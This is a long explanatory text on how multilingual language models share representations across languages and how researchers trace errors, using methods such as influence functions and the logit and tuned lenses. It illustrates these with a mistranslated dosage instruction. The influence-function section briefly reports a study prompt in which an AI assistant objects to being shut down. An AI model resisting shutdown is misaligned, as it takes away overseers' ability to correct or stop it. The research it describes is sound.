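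Small-scale experiments on pretrained language models provide related evidence. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked three models of 1–1.7 billion parameters questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar). When he overwrote 12 selected neurons with their values from the simpler question of who the main character is, the models usually answered "Simba" instead. For some of the questions where this worked, he found two groups of neurons with no member in common, each sufficient to change the preferred answer. He found such groups in 3 of 10 cases for a Qwen model, 7 of 10 for a Llama model and 7 of 8 for a Gemma model. He identified them from the scores of the first answer token and did not check the models' full replies.

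Such alternatives were more common when the two answers had close scores. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer led by less than 4, and in 4 of the 13 where it led by more. However, Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing the data. In the clinic example, *once* led *una* by only 0.2. If the pattern holds, engineers should least expect to find a single group of neurons responsible in near ties like this one.

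Yavuz also found neurons that affected the model's answers without encoding the relevant concept. On questions about capital cities, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, but replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals made almost no difference. Their values barely varied between questions, so the model seemed to depend on their steady contribution rather than on any information they held about a particular capital, such as Paris.

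Whether several valid explanations are a problem depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts what the network will do or lets someone control it. An engineer trying to remove the eleven-tablet error might not care which explanation is true, as long as the repair works. But if a second group of neurons can also produce *once*, disabling the first group may correct the test sentence and leave the error in other sentences.

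### One Japanese word for foot and leg

Concepts themselves can differ between languages. The Japanese dictionary site tkgje.jp gives two meanings for *ashi*, "foot" and "leg", and notes that Japanese has no separate word for each. Its examples include feet that hurt because the shoes are too small and a man with long legs. *Carving the body at its joints*, a study of words for body parts, gives these terms from languages that divide the body differently, including Jahai, a language of the Malay Peninsula.

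| Language | Upper leg | Lower leg | Foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jahai | blᵼˀ | gor | can |
| Dutch | been | been | voet |
| Japanese | ashi | ashi | ashi |
| Indonesian | kaki | kaki | kaki |

Japanese speakers can still tell feet from legs. Japanese has a word for the ankle, *ashikubi*, and writing can separate the two senses. According to tkgje.jp's *脚(あし)*, 脚 means the whole leg and 足 means the foot, although the two overlap in casual writing and sound the same. A network that reads text could use the choice of character as a clue when the writer makes the distinction, and would otherwise depend on context.

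Suppose a patient writes in Japanese that her *ashi* hurts, and the clinic's model must translate this into English. *Ashi* can mean "foot" or "leg", and the sentence doesn't show which she means. The network might have one feature for the whole limb and another for the foot, separate features for foot and leg that are both half active, or some arrangement that occurs only in Japanese. A researcher who expects the hidden state to match that of "My foot hurts" would count the second arrangement as a failure to share concepts, although it accurately reflects the sentence. A close match could be worse for the patient, because it might mean that the model represented the pain as being in the foot without evidence.

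A shared representation is a pattern that is much the same for equivalent text in different languages, so the definition depends on a prior judgement about which texts are equivalent. That judgement is often easy. "Once a day" and *una vez al día* mean the same thing, so lexical mismatch between the languages does not explain the eleven-tablet error.

### From toy models to a multilingual network

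There is good evidence that some individual neurons do match human concepts. Elhage and colleagues point out that some neurons in vision networks detect curves and little else, and that researchers have found similar neurons in different networks. Yavuz cites a 2026 essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, which argues that many individual MLP neurons in language models are already readable. He also cites Arora and colleagues, who traced how a model gets from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, and found small sets of neurons that represent the intermediate steps. Superposition can make some neurons unreadable without making all of them so, and the toy models contained both single-purpose and polysemantic neurons.

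Those models also leave out much of what makes language difficult. Their features were artificial and, in most experiments, occurred independently of one another. The features were also known in advance, whereas nobody has a list of the features in a language model. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks, and suspected that some of the neat geometry was specific to their setup.

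When features did not occur independently, those that were active together tended to get perpendicular directions, which limited interference, while those that were never active together tended to get opposed directions. Most training text is in one language at a time, so features specific to English wording and features specific to Spanish wording would rarely be active together and might overlap. Translation activates both kinds in the same prompt, so the overlap would do the most harm there. This extrapolates from networks with two dimensions, but researchers could test it by checking whether languages interfere with each other more in translation than in ordinary Spanish writing.

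Rare languages may have a further disadvantage. Elhage and colleagues took five features stored as a pentagon and made one of them rarer. Its neighbours moved closer to it, and once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement no longer included it. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise calls rare features natural candidates for superposition and says that frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. A dose expression in a language with little training data could be both rare and safety-critical, but training would not account for its importance to safety unless the data reflected it.

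Superposition is also a reason a repair in one language might damage another. Suppose only B is active in the triangle and an engineer removes everything along A's direction. B's reading falls from 1 to 3/4, even though A is inactive. The loss is the square of the overlap between the two directions. At the smallest overlap possible for a million features in 4,096 dimensions, it would be about 0.02%, which few users would notice. The theory therefore explains how the damage could arise, but not whether it is large enough to matter. It also leaves open whether the clinic's model has one direction for "once a day" in both languages or a separate one for each, and whether the Spanish passes through English inside the model.

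## How training links languages, and whether an error can be traced to its data

A multilingual model can learn to represent "once a day" and *una vez al día* in much the same way without a dictionary. The best-studied case is multilingual BERT, which Google trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages. BERT is a transformer that fills gaps in text using the words on both sides. Its training didn't match sentences with their translations, yet when researchers trained it further on a task in English, it could also do the task in other languages. They call this cross-lingual transfer, and in 2019 and 2020 several groups retrained BERT under altered conditions to find out what causes it.

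### Four possible causes

Limited capacity may be one reason training links languages. Suppose a neuron makes expressions of time more likely after a dose of medicine. If the hidden state for *tableta* is close to the one for "tablet", that neuron improves predictions in both Spanish and English, and the network does not need a second one. Training favours whatever improves prediction, so a network with few weights to spare may end up with similar hidden states for the two words.

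This can only work if the languages share structure. *Tableta* tends to occur near *día* and *médico*, much as "tablet" occurs near "day" and "doctor", so the same weights can be useful for both.

Shared tokens might also help link languages. "Paris" and "DNA" have the same spelling and meaning in many languages, and researchers call such strings anchor points. *Once* would be a misleading anchor between English and Spanish, because in Spanish it means "eleven".

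Finally, the training data may contain parallel text, meaning the same material in two languages. This makes the patterns in the two languages more alike, even if nobody marks which sentences correspond.

### Experiments on multilingual BERT

K, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested the role of shared tokens in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* by inventing a language. They replaced every character in the English Wikipedia with a different one by adding a large constant to its numerical code. This "Fake-English" had the grammar and content of English but shared no characters with any other language. They then trained models on two languages at a time and tested them on textual entailment, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

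| Text used to train the two-language model | Accuracy in Spanish | Accuracy in Hindi | Accuracy in Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and the other language | 72.3% | 60.1% | 66.4% |
| Fake-English and the other language | 70.9% | 59.6% | 65.7% |
| Both languages with the words in each sentence heavily shuffled | 62.5% | 43.1% | 53.6% |
| Fake-English and random words at their usual frequencies in the other language | 35.4% | 36.3% | 34.4% |

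Removing all the shared tokens lowered scores by at most 1.4 percentage points. Shuffling the words lowered them far more, and a model that could learn only how often each word occurs did little better than guessing. K and colleagues concluded that structure matters much more than shared vocabulary. But shuffling probably makes a model worse in every language, so some of that drop may be unrelated to transfer.

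They also found that depth mattered. With total weights held at roughly 136 million, a one-layer model scored 45.0% in Russian and a 24-layer model scored 67.6%. The number of attention heads made little difference.

Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, got a similar result for shared tokens with French, Russian and Chinese. When the languages shared no tokens, average accuracy on entailment fell by 1.1 points. They then gave each language its own copy of some of the lower layers in an eight-layer model. Separating the bottom three layers lowered average accuracy by 3.4 points. Separating the bottom six lowered it by 22.6 points, and accuracy in Chinese fell from 68.3% to 37.4%. The languages therefore need to share a good part of the network, though not all of it.

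In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a separate BERT model for each language, with no shared weights. Using a bilingual dictionary or translated sentences, they learned a rotation that roughly aligned one model's hidden states with another's. The individual numbers in those states did not correspond between models, as the previous section's argument about axes would predict, but the arrangement of words and sentences was similar. The researchers suggest that joint training finds this match without a dictionary because aligning text with similar meanings saves capacity. The rotation shows that the match exists, but it does not test this explanation.

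Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, tested that explanation more directly. They trained very small models on the New Testament in English and Fake-English, and scored them from 0 to 1 on how well their hidden states matched equivalent words and sentences. The standard model scored 0.70. Three small features of BERT still connected the two languages:

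- Both used the same position embeddings, which are lists of numbers that mark a token's place in the sentence. Separate ones reduced the score to 0.30.
- Both used the same special tokens, such as the one that marks a gap. Separate ones reduced it to 0.66.
- BERT's training replaces some words with random ones, which could come from either language. Without this step the score was 0.68.

With all three connections removed, the score fell to 0.12, although the model still predicted text nearly as well as before. When the researchers also made the model much larger, the score fell to 0.00. This supports the capacity explanation, since a model with more weights than it needs can handle the two languages separately. But the test was extreme, because it trained a full-sized BERT on only 17,000 sentences per language, and the larger model still scored 0.58 with the three connections in place.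 On a more realistic amount of text, K and colleagues increased a model from 133 million to 283 million weights, and its accuracy in Russian hardly changed (65.7% and 65.4%).

Dufter and Schütze also reversed the word order of every Fake-English sentence. This was a cleaner test than shuffling because the reversed text was about as predictable as the original. The score fell to 0.01. They suspect the position embeddings were responsible, because the first word of an English sentence now corresponded to the last word of its Fake-English counterpart, whose position varied with the length of the sentence. Reversing real German had a milder effect, lowering accuracy on entailment from 57% to 41%.

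The evidence on parallel text is less clear. When Dufter and Schütze used one half of the New Testament for English and the other half for Fake-English, the score dropped from 0.70 to 0.25. But each language had only half as much text, and the model was worse at predicting new text. When Wu and colleagues used Wikipedia for English and general web pages for the other languages, the entailment score fell by only 1.4 points. The amount of text may matter more than whether it is parallel. *A Study of Cross-Lingual Ability and Language-specific Information in Multilingual BERT* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) found that the size of the training data and the length of context the model sees are both crucial.

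These experiments explain average performance, but we can learn little from them about individual errors. Giving the English "once" and the Spanish *once* separate tokens would probably leave average accuracy almost unchanged, as Fake-English did, but it might still remove the eleven-tablet error. Nobody could tell from a drop of about one point which sentences had changed.

### When matching languages forces errors

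Shared representations are useful, but making the hidden states of different languages impossible to tell apart can force a translation system to make mistakes, even with unlimited data and computing power. Zhao, Hu and Risteski (2020) proved this in *On Learning Language-Invariant Representations for Universal Machine Translation*.

Their simplest case has two source languages and one target language, and the decoder works only from the encoder's representation of the source sentence. The proof compares distributions, which give the probability of each possible sentence or representation. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no outcome is possible under both.

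Let d be the distance between the correct target texts of the two translation tasks, and let e be the largest distance the encoder leaves between the representations of the two source languages. The proof has three steps.

1. The decoder cannot separate what the encoder has merged, so the distance between its outputs for the two languages is at most e.
2. For each language, the system's outputs can differ in distribution from the correct translations only because of sentences it gets wrong. That distance is therefore at most the error rate.
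3. Distances obey the triangle inequality, so going from one set of correct translations to the other by way of the two sets of outputs cannot be shorter than going directly. Hence d ≤ error₁ + e + error₂.

Rearranging gives the bound:

error₁ + error₂ ≥ d − e

Suppose the English side of a Spanish–English collection is 60% news and 40% pharmacy labels, and the English side of a Korean–English collection is 60% the same kind of news and 40% football reports. If no sentence is both a label and a football report, d = 0.4. If the encoder makes Spanish and Korean indistinguishable to within e = 0.05, the two error rates sum to at least d − e = 0.35, so at least one is 0.175 or more. To match the collections this closely, the encoder has to give some Spanish and Korean sentences the same representation even though their meanings differ, and the decoder cannot translate both correctly.

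An encoder that merged only sentences with the same meaning would avoid the problem, because it would keep labels and football reports apart. Then e would be 0.4 and the bound would be zero. The theorem is therefore an argument against forcing whole collections of text to look alike, not against sharing representations between sentences that mean the same thing.

The theorem also assumes that each sentence has exactly one correct translation, so in the clinic's case one of two equally good translations, *una vez al día* and *al día*, would count as an error. It also requires the decoder to work from the shared representation alone. Zhao and colleagues note that a decoder with direct access to the source sentence, for example through attention, can do better than the bound allows. The clinic's model attends to the English words as it generates Spanish, so the theorem does not apply to it directly.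 A similar bound holds for systems with many target languages if the representation may still indicate which language to translate into.

Zhao and colleagues also proved a positive result under stronger assumptions. They assumed that every sentence comes from a point in a common space of meanings, that each language has its own reversible function from meanings to sentences, and that every collection covers the same mix of meanings. Then d = 0 and the bound disappears. A system also doesn't need translations for every pair of languages, only enough pairs to connect all the languages through chains, so 100 languages need 99 pairs instead of 4,950.

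The error for a pair without training data is then at most 2ρ² times the sum of the errors along the chain, where ρ limits how much the functions can magnify small differences and the error is a squared distance between vectors. With ρ = 1 and errors of 0.01 for Spanish–English and 0.02 for English–Korean, the error for Spanish–Korean is at most 0.06, provided there is enough training text. Shorter chains give better guarantees, which favours a design with one central language.

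Real languages do not fully meet these conditions. The Japanese word *ashi* can mean "foot" or "leg", so no function can determine the correct English translation from the word alone. Zhao and colleagues extend the result to cases where one meaning can produce several sentences, but this does not recover a distinction that a language leaves unstated.

### Interference and the curse of multilinguality

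When languages share weights, training on one can also worsen performance in another. In Google's early translation model, repeating German text more often during training improved German translation but harmed French.

Conneau and colleagues introduced the phrase "curse of multilinguality" in 2020. According to Dufter and Schütze, Conneau's team showed that the quality of a model with a fixed number of weights falls as the number of languages grows. The usual explanation is that each language gets a smaller share of the network's capacity.

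K and colleagues' figures allow a small test of this explanation, although they did not present them for that purpose. They trained two-language models, a four-language model of the same size, and a second four-language model with about 15% as many weights and slightly more layers. The table gives the models' accuracy on entailment.

| Model | Spanish | Russian | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and one other language, 133 million weights | 72.3% | 66.4% | 60.1% |
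| Four languages, 133 million weights | 70.0% | 65.2% | 50.7% |
| Four languages, 20 million weights | 65.3% | 60.3% | 51.1% |

Going from two languages to four lowered the scores for Spanish and Russian by a point or two, but lowered the score for Hindi, which had the least training text, by 9.4 points. The four-language model's exposure to less Hindi is a more likely cause than the lack of capacity behind the curse of multilinguality. If the model trained for the usual number of steps, it had to divide them among four languages instead of two. If Hindi had suffered from a lack of capacity, removing most of the weights should have made it worse, and it did not. The comparison covers only a few models, so it cannot rule out a shortage of capacity in systems with a hundred languages.

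Adding weights may not fully solve the problem either. Dufter and Schütze's results suggest that too much spare capacity can weaken the links between languages, though they doubt that a model trained on 104 Wikipedias could be made large enough for this to happen. Wu and colleagues found that giving languages their own layers reduced transfer. An engineer who separates Spanish from English to prevent interference may therefore lose some of what the Spanish model gains from English text.

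In a newer example, a language with more training data appears to help one with less. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed a model with seven billion weights through its training. The training data contained much less Ukrainian than Russian, but for rare facts that the model eventually recalled correctly, its learning curve in Ukrainian closely followed the one in Russian. The two languages are closely related and use nearly the same script, so the result may not extend to pairs such as Korean and Spanish.

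### Estimating the influence of a document

Transfer makes errors harder to trace, because the relevant document might be in another language. Retraining the model without each document in turn takes too much computation, so researchers use influence functions, a method from statistics, to estimate how removing a document would change the model.

Let θ be the model's weights, z a training document, and L(z, θ) the loss on that document, a measure of how badly the model predicts it. Let f be the quantity to explain. For the clinic, f could be the score of *once* minus the score of *una* after *tableta*. The influence of z on f is

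I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here ∇L(z, θ) is the rate at which the loss on document z changes with each weight, and ∇f(θ) is the same for f. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives of the average loss over the training set. Its inverse accounts for how much each change to the weights would harm predictions on the rest of the data. With N training documents, adding another copy of z changes f by about I(z)/N, and removing z changes it by about −I(z)/N.

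As an example of the formula, suppose a model has a single weight, θ, which is its prediction of the number of tablets a day. Training sets θ to the average of ten labels, nine of 1 and one of 11, so θ = 2. If the loss on a label y is (θ − y)²/2, then H = 1 and the gradient for the bad label is 2 − 11 = −9, so its influence on the prediction is 9. Because it is one of ten labels, the estimated effect of removing it is −9/10, which would lower the prediction to 1.1. The true new average is 1.0. The estimate is slightly off because the formula scales up the effect of a very small change linearly.

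For a large language model, the main obstacle is the size of the Hessian, which would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries for a model with 52 billion weights. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used a series of approximations to make the calculation feasible for models of that size.

They replaced H with G + λI, where G is a simpler matrix called the Gauss–Newton Hessian, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. This replacement always has an inverse, while H may not have one in a model that has not finished training. But the result then estimates how the trained model would change if its weights and outputs had to stay close to their current values, instead of what would happen after retraining from scratch.

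Grosse and colleagues then treated the layers as independent and approximated each layer's part of G with two much smaller matrices, one calculated from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, this replaces about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ numbers with about 285 million. Correcting the approximate matrix's eigenvalues, which measure its size in different directions, recovers some of the lost accuracy. This method, called EK-FAC, was about as accurate as a slower standard method. Accuracy here meant how closely the results matched the answer to the modified question above, and they did not test how well that question reflects what happens in training.

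They also considered only the weights in the MLPs, left out the later fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant, and searched only part of the training data. They narrowed the search partly with a filter based on TF-IDF, a standard measure of how many distinctive words two texts share. Such a filter would tend to discard a Korean label that had influenced a Spanish answer, because the two share almost no words.

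Even with these limits, Grosse and colleagues found a clear change with model size. One test used an answer in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the 20 most influential texts shared short strings of words with the answer but had little to do with its meaning. For a model with 52 billion, the top texts shared few words with the answer but described similar situations, such as a man struggling to survive in a desert. They report the same shift towards abstraction for cross-lingual generalisation, in which training text in one language affects a model's output in another. So for a large model, searching for documents that contain *once* might miss the most influential ones.

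The order of phrases also affected a training text's influence, which was substantial only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. In the reverse order, the influence fell almost to zero. If the same holds for translation, a label with Spanish above English would do little to teach a model to translate from English into Spanish, even though it contains the right pair of phrases.

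Influence was spread very unevenly across documents but was not concentrated in a few. Grosse and colleagues took this as evidence that models do not usually answer by memorising a handful of texts.

Individual rankings may be unreliable. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested the method on several tasks and found that it performed poorly in most settings. They blame errors in approximating the Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged. More fundamentally, they argue that a change in a model's weights need not correspond to a change in its behaviour. If so, a more accurate calculation would not help. An engineer could still use influence scores to choose documents for a retraining experiment, but a high score alone is weak evidence that a document caused the error.

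### Following facts through training

Another approach is to test a model repeatedly during training. Liu and colleagues did this with OLMo-7B, whose developers published its training data and many checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). They asked each checkpoint about 1,197 facts, such as the capital of France, in 12 languages. To estimate how often the model had seen a fact, they counted the training documents that contained both its subject and its answer in the language of the question.

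The model recalled facts in English with about 80% accuracy after 50,000 training steps, an eighth of the way through training, and barely improved after that. In Arabic, Japanese and Korean, it usually stopped improving within 2,000 steps, at a much lower level. In French, Spanish and Catalan, it continued to improve.

A fact's frequency in the training data was the best predictor of whether the model knew it. By the end of training, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the chance of a correct answer was 0.93. But the model also correctly answered some questions about facts that were rare in the language of the question. To find these, Liu and colleagues chose the frequency cut-off for each language that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Only 7 correct answers in English fell below the cut-off, compared with 238 in Korean and 384 in Catalan. The researchers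 attribute the non-English cases mainly to transfer from English.

These counts probably overstate transfer. The cut-off in Arabic was 3,485 documents, so a "rare" Arabic fact could still have appeared in thousands of Arabic texts. Many of the surprising successes also involved questions with few possible answers, such as which continent a country is on, which a model could sometimes guess. A shared alphabet can hide transfer, however. "France" and "Paris" have the same spelling in English and French, so the count for French includes English documents.

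Liu and colleagues also compared the model's hidden states for each question and its English version. These were more similar for rare facts the model got right than for those it got wrong, and the difference became clear after roughly 50,000 training steps. In Arabic, Greek and Korean, however, the model could already answer over 60% of the surprising cases after 20,000 steps, so the greater similarity may have been partly a result of learning the facts and not its cause. Similarity also increased for facts the model never learned, so it cannot be enough for transfer by itself.

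Spelling seems to matter more here than in the BERT experiments. Latin-script languages benefited across a wider range of facts, and language family did not fully explain the pattern. The model kept improving in Turkish, which is unrelated to English but uses the Latin alphabet, and stopped improving early in Greek, which is distantly related to English but uses a different alphabet. This is compatible with the BERT results, because entailment depends on general knowledge of how sentences work, while a fact about Paris depends on one particular name. A model that has learned the fact in English can reuse it in Turkish if the name is spelled the same. But Liu and colleagues observed a single model and did not train others on controlled mixtures of languages, so they could not show that a shared alphabet caused the difference.

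### Why there may be no document to blame

A multilingual model can learn a fact from English documents and state it in Spanish, even if no Spanish document contains it. The English documents teach the model to connect a subject with an answer. Other documents, in both languages, lead it to represent the subject's Spanish name much like the English one, so the Spanish name can lead to the same answer.

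A simplified calculation shows why it is hard to assign responsibility. Suppose the score of the answer in Spanish is a × b, where a is the strength of the association in English and b is the degree to which the Spanish question produces the same hidden state as the English one. If 1,000 English documents each add 0.002 to a, and 10,000 other documents each add 0.00005 to b, then a is 2, b is 0.5, and the Spanish score is 1.

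Removing one English document lowers the score by 0.1%, and removing one of the others lowers it by 0.01%, so an engineer who tested documents one at a time would see almost no effect. Yet removing either whole group would reduce the score to zero, so each group is responsible for all of it. The separate effects of removing each document add up to 2, twice the actual score. No single way of dividing responsibility between the groups is uniquely correct, and dividing it is even harder in a real network, because each training step changes the effect of later steps.

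The eleven-tablet error could still have a simple source, such as a batch of badly translated labels, so an engineer should first search the training data for *once veces al día*. But the search might find nothing. The model could have learned "once a day" from correct English leaflets and *once* from correct Spanish texts about times and prices, and combined them wrongly because the two words share a token. In that case every document that contributed to the error would be accurate, and deleting any of them would remove good training data.

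## Measuring shared representations in hidden states

If a model can combine accurate documents into an error, a search of the training data may never show why the clinic's model wrote *once*. An engineer could instead examine the hidden states the model computed before writing that word. A popular idea is that these states are in effect English, whatever language the user sees, which would make English the model's pivot language. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, quote a 2023 news report claiming that a chatbot thinks in English and translates into Estonian at the last moment. They knew of no earlier experiment testing this idea, and much of the later work responds to theirs.

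A hidden state has no inherent language, so researchers looking for a pivot language need a method that assigns a language to each state. They call the assigned language the latent language. They cannot observe it directly, and different methods often assign different latent languages to the same state.

### Reading a word from an intermediate layer

Hidden states have the same length at every layer, so an engineer can take the state h after any layer and multiply it by the output matrix W_U, which the model itself uses only at the end:

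p = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here norm is the model's final normalisation step. This method, called the logit lens and introduced in 2020, gives the probabilities the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing.

Wendler and colleagues applied it to Llama-2, a family of three models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Almost 90% of Llama-2's training data was English and only 0.13% was Chinese, although that still came to about 2.6 billion tokens. The test needed prompts whose right answer was obvious and belonged to only one language. The researchers found 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations. A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by *fleur* ("flower"), which the model had to translate as 花.

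At each layer they recorded the probabilities of 花 and "flower". The table shows the pattern for translation into Chinese in the largest model.

| Layers | Uncertainty about the next token | Token energy | Version with the higher probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to 30% | Chinese |

An uncertainty of 14 bits means a choice among about 16,000 equally likely tokens, and 1–2 bits means a choice among two to four. So the logit lens already produced a clear answer with the right meaning in the middle layers, but usually in English. The smaller models showed much the same pattern, as did all three models when filling a gap in a Chinese sentence.

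The detour through English was weaker when the model only had to repeat a word. In Chinese, the probability of the right word rose alongside that of its English version. In French, German and Russian, the English version still rose first. Wendler and colleagues suspect this difference depends on the model's vocabulary. All of their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian.

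A token energy of only 20% kept Wendler and colleagues from concluding that there is an English pivot, though these results look like good evidence for one. Token energy measures how closely a hidden state lines up with the rows of the output matrix, scaled so that 100% is typical of the rows themselves. At 20%, most of the hidden state has little effect on the logit lens, though later layers may still depend on it. Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers represent concepts, and that English words lie closer to these concepts than words in other languages do.

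An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, the first representing the concept of a flower and the second representing language, positive for English and negative for Chinese. The output row for "flower" is (3, 1) and the row for 花 is (2, −2). A hidden state of (2, 0) contains the concept but nothing about language. It scores 6 for "flower" and 4 for 花, so the logit lens gives "flower" a probability of about 88%. If later layers add (0, −2), the scores become 4 and 8, and 花 becomes the more likely word. The logit lens would show a switch from English to Chinese, although the model never represented English.

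The measurements are consistent with this account but do not prove it. Wendler and colleagues say they understand little about how the proposed concept space is structured, and their tasks were simple and mostly involved single words. Llama-2 is also an old model trained on an unusually high proportion of English text, so its results may not apply to newer models.

### Correcting the lens

The logit lens assumes that the output matrix can decode a hidden state from layer 20 the same way it decodes one from the last layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that this assumption often fails. For BLOOM, a multilingual model, and OPT-125M, a small model, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the word the model had just read rather than a plausible next word.

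They also found that the logit lens systematically favours certain words regardless of the text. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's probabilities, averaged over many texts, differed from the model's average output probabilities by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of a very small Pythia model and a much larger one differ by only 0.0068 bits. If many of the favoured words were English, the lens would show an English pivot where none existed.

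Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, adjusts the hidden state before the output step:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(Ah + b)

The tuned lens has a separate matrix A and list of numbers b for each layer. The researchers train only A and b, leaving the model unchanged, so that each layer's reading comes as close as possible to the model's final probabilities. These readings had much less bias and predicted text better. Removing the directions that most affected the tuned lens also tended to change the model's own output disproportionately, so the lens seems to use information that matters to the model.

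The training goal is a drawback for finding a pivot, though. Suppose the output row for *una* is (1, 2) and the row for *once* is (2, −2). After layer 20, the hidden state at *tableta* is (1, 0), so *una* scores 1 and *once* scores 2, and the logit lens shows the wrong word, *once*. The later layers add (2, 1), which gives final scores of 5 for *una* and 4 for *once*, so the model correctly writes *una*.

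If the later layers add (2, 1) to every text, there was no error, because the rest of the network always supplies the missing part. A tuned lens would learn b = (2, 1) and show *una* at layer 20. But the later layers might add (2, 1) only on prompts like this one, to correct a real mistake. A tuned lens trained on many such prompts could learn the same correction and hide the mistake. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens for this reason. It might have learned to turn an English intermediate state into the Chinese output, which would have removed the signal they were looking for.

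### Three methods, one set of hidden states

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, tested whether the choice of method affects the answer. They applied the logit lens, the tuned lens and a geometric probe to the same hidden states, using up to 12 models, most with 7–9 billion weights, and up to 27 languages.

The geometric probe does not involve the output matrix. For each layer, Bayazit and colleagues collected hidden states from up to 100 texts per language and fitted a Gaussian distribution, a bell-shaped cloud with a centre and a spread, to each language's states. Together the clouds form a Gaussian mixture model, or GMM. The probability that a new hidden state h belongs to language k is then

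q(k) = N_k(h) / (N_1(h) + N_2(h) + … + N_L(h))

where N_k(h) is the density of language k's cloud at h and L is the number of languages. A state near the centre of the Turkish cloud counts as Turkish, whatever word it would produce through the output matrix.

Ordinary text has no list of correct answers, so the researchers used each lens to generate short continuations from intermediate layers and labelled their language with a classifier. Their main test of this kind used 882 exam questions in ten languages. None of the questions was in English, but English was one of the possible labels.

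Suppose a hidden state from a Turkish question is 50% English, 30% Turkish and 20% French according to the logit lens, but 60% Turkish, 25% French and 15% English according to the geometric probe. Bayazit and colleagues would count only the first reading as a pivot to English, because only its top language differs from the language of the question. They would also record a disagreement between the two readings.

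These disagreements were systematic. The logit lens gave English much more probability than the geometric probe did, especially in the third quarter of the layers. The difference was largest in models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1. The tuned lens also favoured the language of the question, perhaps because of the problem Wendler and colleagues had predicted.

The readings still reflected real differences between models. Llama-2 often kept a high probability on English words through many layers, even on translation prompts that contained no English. The effect was weaker in Aya-23 and weaker still in Apertus, two models designed for many languages. Under the geometric probe, Llama-2 pivoted to a mixture of English and other languages, Aya-23 to English for a limited stretch of layers, and Apertus almost entirely to languages other than English. By either method, then,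 it would be wrong to claim that language models in general work in English.

Apertus and the mostly English OLMo-2 have public checkpoints, so Bayazit and colleagues could repeat the comparison at ten points in training, from about 210 billion tokens to 4 trillion. In OLMo-2, the geometric probe separated the languages clearly from the first checkpoint. The decoded text took another 20–30% of training to settle on one language, and confident pivots in that text slowly became more common. In Apertus, the results of both methods changed sharply between about 20% and 40% of training. Agreement between the methods stayed low throughout training in both models and was lowest in Apertus.

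Neither the subject of the questions nor the later instruction tuning that turns a model into an assistant did much to explain the disagreement, although the researchers had expected instruction tuning to favour English. Adding candidate languages lowered the top probability and produced more pivots, as one would expect when more languages compete.

Bayazit and colleagues can document the disagreement, but they have no ground truth to show which method is right, and the question may not have a single answer. A hidden state can lie among states from Turkish text and still be closest to an English word in the output matrix. The geometric probe also learns its clouds from the language of the text the model is reading, while a lens estimates what the model might write next, so some of the disagreement comes from the methods measuring different things.

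### When most hidden states point the same way

There are also several measures of whether languages share representations, which is a different question from which language a hidden state belongs to. Many rely on the cosine between two hidden states, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. But hidden states tend to point in nearly the same direction, which is called anisotropy, so even unrelated states can have a high cosine.

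Two hidden states can have a high cosine because of a component that every state shares. For example, the cosine of (10, 1) and (10, −1) is 99/101, or about 0.98. If every hidden state in the model has a 10 in the first position, that 10 doesn't help distinguish one state from another. Subtracting the average state, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1.

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, studied how anisotropy, the tendency of hidden states to point in similar directions, affects measures of sharing. They used 21 models from five families: the multilingual BLOOM, XGLM and Qwen3; SmolLM3, which supports several languages; and OPT, which is mostly English. At the layers where sharing peaked, two hidden states picked at random had an average cosine similarity between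 0.86 and 0.99. The hidden states of two unrelated sentences could therefore have a cosine similarity of 0.9.

The researchers applied four measures of sharing to the same 1,012 sentences in ten languages. Two of them compare a pair of languages, using one averaged hidden state per sentence. Let X hold these states for the English sentences, one per row, and Y the states for their Spanish translations in the same order.

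- **CKA** (centered kernel alignment) is high if sentences with similar hidden states in English have translations with similar hidden states in Spanish. After subtracting each column's average, it is ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M.
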